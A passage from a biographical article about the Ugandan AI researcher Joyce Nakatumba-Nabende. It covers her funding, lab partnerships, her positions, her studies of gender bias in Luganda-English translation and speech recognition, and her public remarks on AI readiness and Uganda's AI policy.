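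The grants support a milder version of Srinivasan's criticism. Funders have a large say in which Ugandan problems get money, and when, but they have not drawn Nakatumba-Nabende into problems foreign to the country, since cassava, sweetpotato and tuberculosis all matter there. Traffic was one of Quinn's three projects in 2009 and the subject of a doctoral thesis she supervised, yet there is no traffic grant on her list. Two grants on large language models began in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made them a worldwide concern. Funders can also influence a project once it is running. The tuberculosis grant is an NIH cooperative agreement (code U01), in which the agency's own staff take a substantial part in the work.

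Some Ugandan money is now available through the college, which has put about 1.2 billion shillings (roughly US$330,000) into small seed grants that help staff start projects and compete for larger awards. Oyana said one NLP project had gone on to attract US$200,000, but he did not name the project or its leader.

The Ugandan government has also begun to help with computing power. On 13 March 2026, Makerere and the Research and Education Network for Uganda (RENU), which provides internet and computing services to universities, commissioned the National AI Research Cloud. RENU supplied the equipment, which consists of servers with graphics processors for training AI models, and storage for datasets. The cloud is part of a training programme for students and start-up founders, which the Office of the President pays for through its science secretariat. Mak-CAD and the Marconi Lab are partners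 in the programme.

Speaking as head of the AI Lab, Nakatumba-Nabende said that AI projects need data, computing power and skills, and that the cloud would supply the computing power, according to RENU (2026). She welcomed the partnership with RENU, but she was not a neutral observer because she sits on the educational technology committee of its board. The programme's participants get access first, followed by other universities and the government. RENU did not say how many processors it had installed, so it's hard to judge how much the cloud will reduce the lab's need for foreign help.

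### Colleagues and partners

Andrew Katumba of the Marconi Lab is one of her most frequent co-authors. Besides the speech projects described above, they have worked on judging sweetpotato root quality from photographs, on an image collection for estimating coffee and cashew yields, and on a study of what Ugandans involved in cervical cancer screening thought of using smartphones for it. Their labs now share Mak-CAD.

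Peter Nabende co-authored the 2024 paper on building text and speech datasets for East African languages. Bainomugisha chairs the Department of Computer Science and announced Nakatumba-Nabende's Gates award in 2019. He is also a founding director of Sunbird AI, which keeps the department linked to Quinn and Mwebaze. He and Nakatumba-Nabende co-authored a 2024 survey of computer science teaching in several African countries.

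Rose Nakasi leads the Makerere AI Health Lab, which grew out of the malaria microscopy work and opened as a separate lab on 30 May 2024. Google had just awarded her main project, Ocular, US$1.5 million to automate the diagnosis of malaria, tuberculosis and cervical cancer. That is more than the whole Mak-CAD grant, so some of the best-funded AI research in the department is outside Nakatumba-Nabende's control. The two still work together, and in 2024 they co-authored a review of software that detects damaged fruit.

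The National Agricultural Research Organisation and the Uganda National Farmers Federation worked with the lab to gather farmers' reports of diseased cassava. Kampala's city authority put the lab's traffic monitoring devices along some of the city's roads. Nakatumba-Nabende also named the Uganda Cancer Institute as a partner. The Ugandan research hub HASH lists her in *Meet our Team* as leader of its theme on vulnerable populations and AI.

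### Present positions

Nakatumba-Nabende is a senior lecturer, which ranks below associate professor. Makerere and an undated profile from the African Research Universities Alliance (ARUA) both give this rank. The profile is titled *Prof. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, but the "Prof." is either a courtesy or a mistake.

RENU identified her as head of the Makerere AI Lab in March 2026, and Makerere named her as principal investigator at the Mak-CAD launch a year earlier. The pages that list her other positions are undated. ARUA lists her as a board member of Data Science Africa, which runs training and conferences across the continent, and as a member of the Educational Advisory Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the international society for computer scientists. She was still active in Data Science Africa in July 2026, when she moderated a panel on data scarcity at its annual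 meeting at Makerere, according to Data Science Africa's *DSA 2026 Workshop Schedule* (2026).

Nakatumba-Nabende's biography from Academic Medical Education describes her as co-chair of the steering committee of DS-I Africa, a health data science consortium. The A+ Alliance, which campaigns for more inclusive algorithms, lists her on its advisory board.

Nakatumba-Nabende's Makerere staff page lists grants but no prizes under its combined heading for awards and grants. The 2019 Gates award came through a competitive scheme, but it was also project funding.

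Oyana handed over leadership of her college on 7 August 2026 and planned to return to the United States. His deputy, Nabende, became acting principal (Makerere University, *Nabende Takes Over as Acting CoCIS Principal as Oyana Ends Eight-Year Tenure*, 2026). He praised the seed grants but said they needed strengthening to have more effect. The university had advertised the permanent post in June and was still trying to fill it when he took over.

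## Research and public statements on responsible AI

Nakatumba-Nabende and several of her funders use the label "responsible AI" for work on fairness, privacy, accountability and how well a system suits its local setting. Makerere University (2025) says that responsible AI principles guide Mak-CAD, whose aims include building AI systems for local needs, improving data, increasing local expertise and bringing AI into policy. Those aims would fit almost any applied AI lab in Africa, and her studies of bias show more concretely what the label means in practice.

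### "He" or "she" in translations from Luganda

Luganda pronouns do not mark gender, so a program translating a Luganda sentence about a person into English often has to supply one. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Luganda-English Machine Translation* (Wairagala, Mukiibi and colleagues, 2022) measured which gender such programs supply. Nakatumba-Nabende was the fifth of seven authors, all from Makerere.

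One of their test sentences was *Ye musawo mu ddwaliro ly'e Mulago*. The English version in the test set is "She is a doctor at Mulago Hospital", but their program produced "He is a doctor at Mulago Hospital". In another sentence, *omusawo*, a form of the same word, appears in English as "nurse", and the program produced "she" where the test set had "he". The Luganda doesn't specify the person's gender in either sentence, so neither output is a mistranslation in itself. Bias can be identified only from a consistent pattern across many sentences.

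The researchers built the program by further training an existing Luganda-English model on about 68,000 sentence pairs from the lab's own corpus, news articles and the Bible. (Their figures for the data split add up to 85,120 pairs, and they don't explain the difference.) When they counted the pronouns on the English side, "he", "him" and "his" were much more common than the others. The Bible may be a large part of the reason, since it supplied about 46% of the sentences and 74% of the English words. The finished program had a BLEU score of 24.6 from Luganda to English.

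They then applied an existing measure, the Translation Gender Bias Index, to their own program and to Google Translate, which had only recently added Luganda. The test used seven kinds of sentence, including sentences about occupations and sentences of praise, and the paper gives a size of 1,000 for each kind. If *p*w is the share of translations that come out feminine, *p*m the share that come out masculine and *p*n the share that stay neutral, the index is

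*P* = √(*p*w × *p*m + *p*n)

A score of 1 means every translation stayed neutral, and 0 means every translation had the same gender. For occupations, 4.9% of the Makerere program's translations were feminine, 34.5% were neutral, and the remaining 60.6% were masculine. The index is then √(0.049 × 0.606 + 0.345), or about 0.61.

| Sentences | System | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
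| Occupations | Makerere | 4.9% | 60.6% | 34.5% | 0.61 |
| Occupations | Google Translate | 0.6% | 52.0% | 47.4% | 0.69 |
| Positive | Makerere | 17.3% | 48.8% | 33.9% | 0.65 |
| Positive | Google Translate | 0.0% | 54.8% | 45.2% | 0.67 |

Averaged over all seven kinds, the Makerere program scored 0.60 and Google Translate 0.67, so Google Translate was less biased by this measure. That ranking looks doubtful because the index mostly measures how often a program stays neutral. On occupations, Google Translate produced about 81 masculine translations for every feminine one, against about 12 for the Makerere program. Google Translate scored higher only because more of its translations avoided gender. A program that split its translations evenly between "he" and "she" would score 0.5, lower than either. The shares of masculine and feminine translations are a better guide to how a program treats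 women.

Wairagala and colleagues write that both systems lean towards "the female stereotype", which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. In every category where both shares are readable, masculine translations far outnumber feminine ones.

One of their two other tests used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words found in similar contexts get similar lists. They trained embeddings on the program's English output and found that words for women lay closer to words about family, and words for men closer to words about careers, which fits the usual stereotype. But the output came from only 1,000 sentences, or roughly 10,000 words, which is very little text for this method. They also report a comparison only between two ways of training the embeddings on the same translations, so it is of little use for comparing translation systems.

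For the other test, Luganda speakers and language experts checked 100 translations by hand. They found that the program translated engineers as men, and nurses and secretaries as women. In one example, it wrote "she" for someone beautiful but not wise and "he" for someone good and wise. In the larger counts, however, the program's translations were feminine more often in positive sentences (17.3%) than in negative ones (9.3%).

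The researchers tried to reduce the bias by training on a set of sentences with examples of both genders, but the BLEU score fell to 12.7, about half the earlier figure, and they don't report whether the bias fell. They thought a better design would detect that a Luganda sentence is gender-neutral and offer the English in both genders, as Google Translate already did for Turkish. Offering both seems the right approach, because the reader may know the doctor's gender, which the program can't determine from the sentence.

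These figures describe a small model and the 2022 version of Google Translate, so they don't show how translation systems handle Luganda now. The 1,000 gendered sentence pairs that the team released for anyone to use are probably less outdated. Conrad Suuna returned to the subject in his master's thesis under Nakatumba-Nabende two years later.

### Whose speech do the recognisers get wrong?

The lab's Luganda radio model made more errors with women's voices than with men's. Nakatumba-Nabende later wrote a systematic review with Kagumire, Kantono and Peter Nabende on how researchers measure and reduce bias in speech recognition for low-resource African languages. The review, for *ACM Computing Surveys*, is dated October 2025.

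*AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) cites the review when describing the shortage of datasets for testing such bias. The three researchers, all at the University of Cape Town, built a test set for Bemba and Nyanja, two languages widely spoken in Zambia. Nakatumba-Nabende was not involved.

In most earlier test sets, different groups read different sentences. If women happen to get the harder ones, a speech recogniser will look biased against women when it isn't. Sikasote and colleagues therefore had 1,000 English sentences from audiobooks translated into Bemba and Nyanja, and assigned the same sentences to men and women, and to native and non-native speakers. The recordings, made by students at the University of Zambia, include about 9 hours of Bemba from 80 speakers and about 18.5 hours of Nyanja from 127 speakers.

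The researchers then tested several models that they had trained further on other recordings in the two languages. They used the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts letters. These are the results, in per cent, for the smaller version of Meta's MMS:

| Language | Native men | Native women | Non-native men | Non-native women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bemba | 20.2 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 23.4 |
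| Nyanja | 29.4 | 28.5 | 49.3 | 42.6 |

All the models did worse with non-native speakers, and in Nyanja the difference was very large. Sikasote and colleagues also report a bias against men in Nyanja, with this model's error rate at 37.8% for men and 33.0% for women. But among native speakers, the gap between men and women was under one percentage point. Most of the overall gap comes from non-native speakers, who made up 42% of the men and 32% of the women. Only 11 of the non-native speakers were women. Background noise may also have widened the gap. The researchers ran these tests on the full dataset, although they had also made a smaller version with equal groups.

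AfriBED therefore fills part of the gap for two languages. It cannot show whether a recogniser works poorly for older people or speakers with regional accents, because all the speakers were between 18 and 25 and more than 70% came from Lusaka. Researchers could use the same method for Luganda, where it would be sensible to test age because the speakers in the Common Voice collection are so young.

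### Large language models

Nakatumba-Nabende's concern with fairness extends to people whom AI systems leave out entirely. In the speech recognition review, she, Imam and their colleagues describe the neglect of African languages as a barrier to digital inclusion. In 2023 she and three co-authors argued that using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, across Africa without regard to local conditions could worsen social and economic inequality.

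Part of their explanation was that the training data contains little African language and few African values and norms. Text is scarce partly because many of the continent's languages are mainly oral and many have competing spelling systems. Internet access and digital skills are also low and unevenly spread. The co-authors considered harms already documented in Africa, harms that researchers had studied only in the West, and possible new ones arising from African norms and practices. Testers can use such a list of potential harms to decide where to look, but it doesn't show how often any of them happens.

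The same year she wrote a chapter on AI ethics in higher education with Suuna and Engineer Bainomugisha, drawing on their experience developing and deploying AI systems. She has more recently worked on data and tests for these models. The bibliography *Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende* lists two such papers from 2025: *Amplify Initiative*, on a platform for local data, and *mSTEB*, which evaluates language models on speech and text tasks in many languages. It also lists her as a co-author of a plan for a working group on the ethical and social effects of generative AI in university computing courses.

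### Panels in Kampala and Nairobi

In April 2025 Nakatumba-Nabende spoke at the Kampala Geopolitics Conference, held at Makerere, on a panel about AI, misinformation and democracy in Africa. Her reported remarks were mostly about whether the continent was ready for AI. *Reclaiming the Narrative* (Atukunda, 2025) quotes her as asking "Are we ready legally?" and reports that she asked the same about technology and regulation. She said that young Africans were already using AI and social media, including to campaign for their rights, and that her own generation had to catch up and "pave the way institutionally".

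The risk she named most directly was exclusion: "We're afraid of being left behind." She said unreliable electricity and internet access were already a problem, and AI added more complexity. This concern fits her research, where the usual problem is a system that works badly, or not at all, for the people around her. She called for institutions to prepare, but Atukunda does not report that she proposed a particular law or regulator.

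Other panellists said more about misinformation and regulation. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a South African research organisation, thought the biggest problem was detecting misuse of AI, and called for better technical literacy. David Gonahasa, from Uganda's science ministry, compared fear of AI to folklore in which people call whatever they do not understand evil. He wanted regulation to be based on accurate local information and warned against importing benchmarks. He was not responding to Nakatumba-Nabende, and their positions are compatible, because a country can lack suitable rules and still do badly by copying another country's.

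On 7 August 2025 she joined a keynote panel on AI in Nairobi at Wikimania, the annual conference of the Wikipedia movement. Wikimania's *Dr. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende* (2025) lists the other speakers as Vukosi Marivate, Selena Deckelmann and Job Mwaura. Lawi (2025) reported in *African tech leaders chart Wikipedia's AI future in Nairobi* that Nakatumba-Nabende and Marivate, a South African data scientist, said generative AI could widen access to knowledge but warned that it carried serious risks if left unchecked.

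"We must ensure that AI supports our mission, not undermining it," she said, and gave speech recognition as an example of AI that helps local communities. Lawi also reports concerns about misinformation, bias and factual errors, without saying who raised them. The panellists saw Wikipedia's more than 260,000 volunteers, who work in 300 languages, as a model for responsible AI. Nakatumba-Nabende knew this volunteer approach from her lab's work on Common Voice.

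According to Wikimania, Nakatumba-Nabende is a member of the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network Africa and a founding member of the Open for Good Alliance, which is concerned with localised data for AI.

### Uganda's AI policy

The Ugandan government has since taken up the question of readiness that she raised in Kampala. Katusiime (2026), in *AI@70*, reports that Uganda and UNESCO validated an assessment of the country's readiness to adopt and govern AI responsibly in June 2026.

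According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by Uganda's Ministry of ICT, the Cabinet first asked for a national AI policy, but the officials drafting it decided that AI was too closely linked to other new technologies to treat alone. The ministry is now preparing a wider strategy for emerging technologies, and it wants more technology that supports local languages. Nakatumba-Nabende does not seem to have commented publicly on the strategy.

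None of her reported remarks deal with catastrophic risk from AI or the loss of human control over it.
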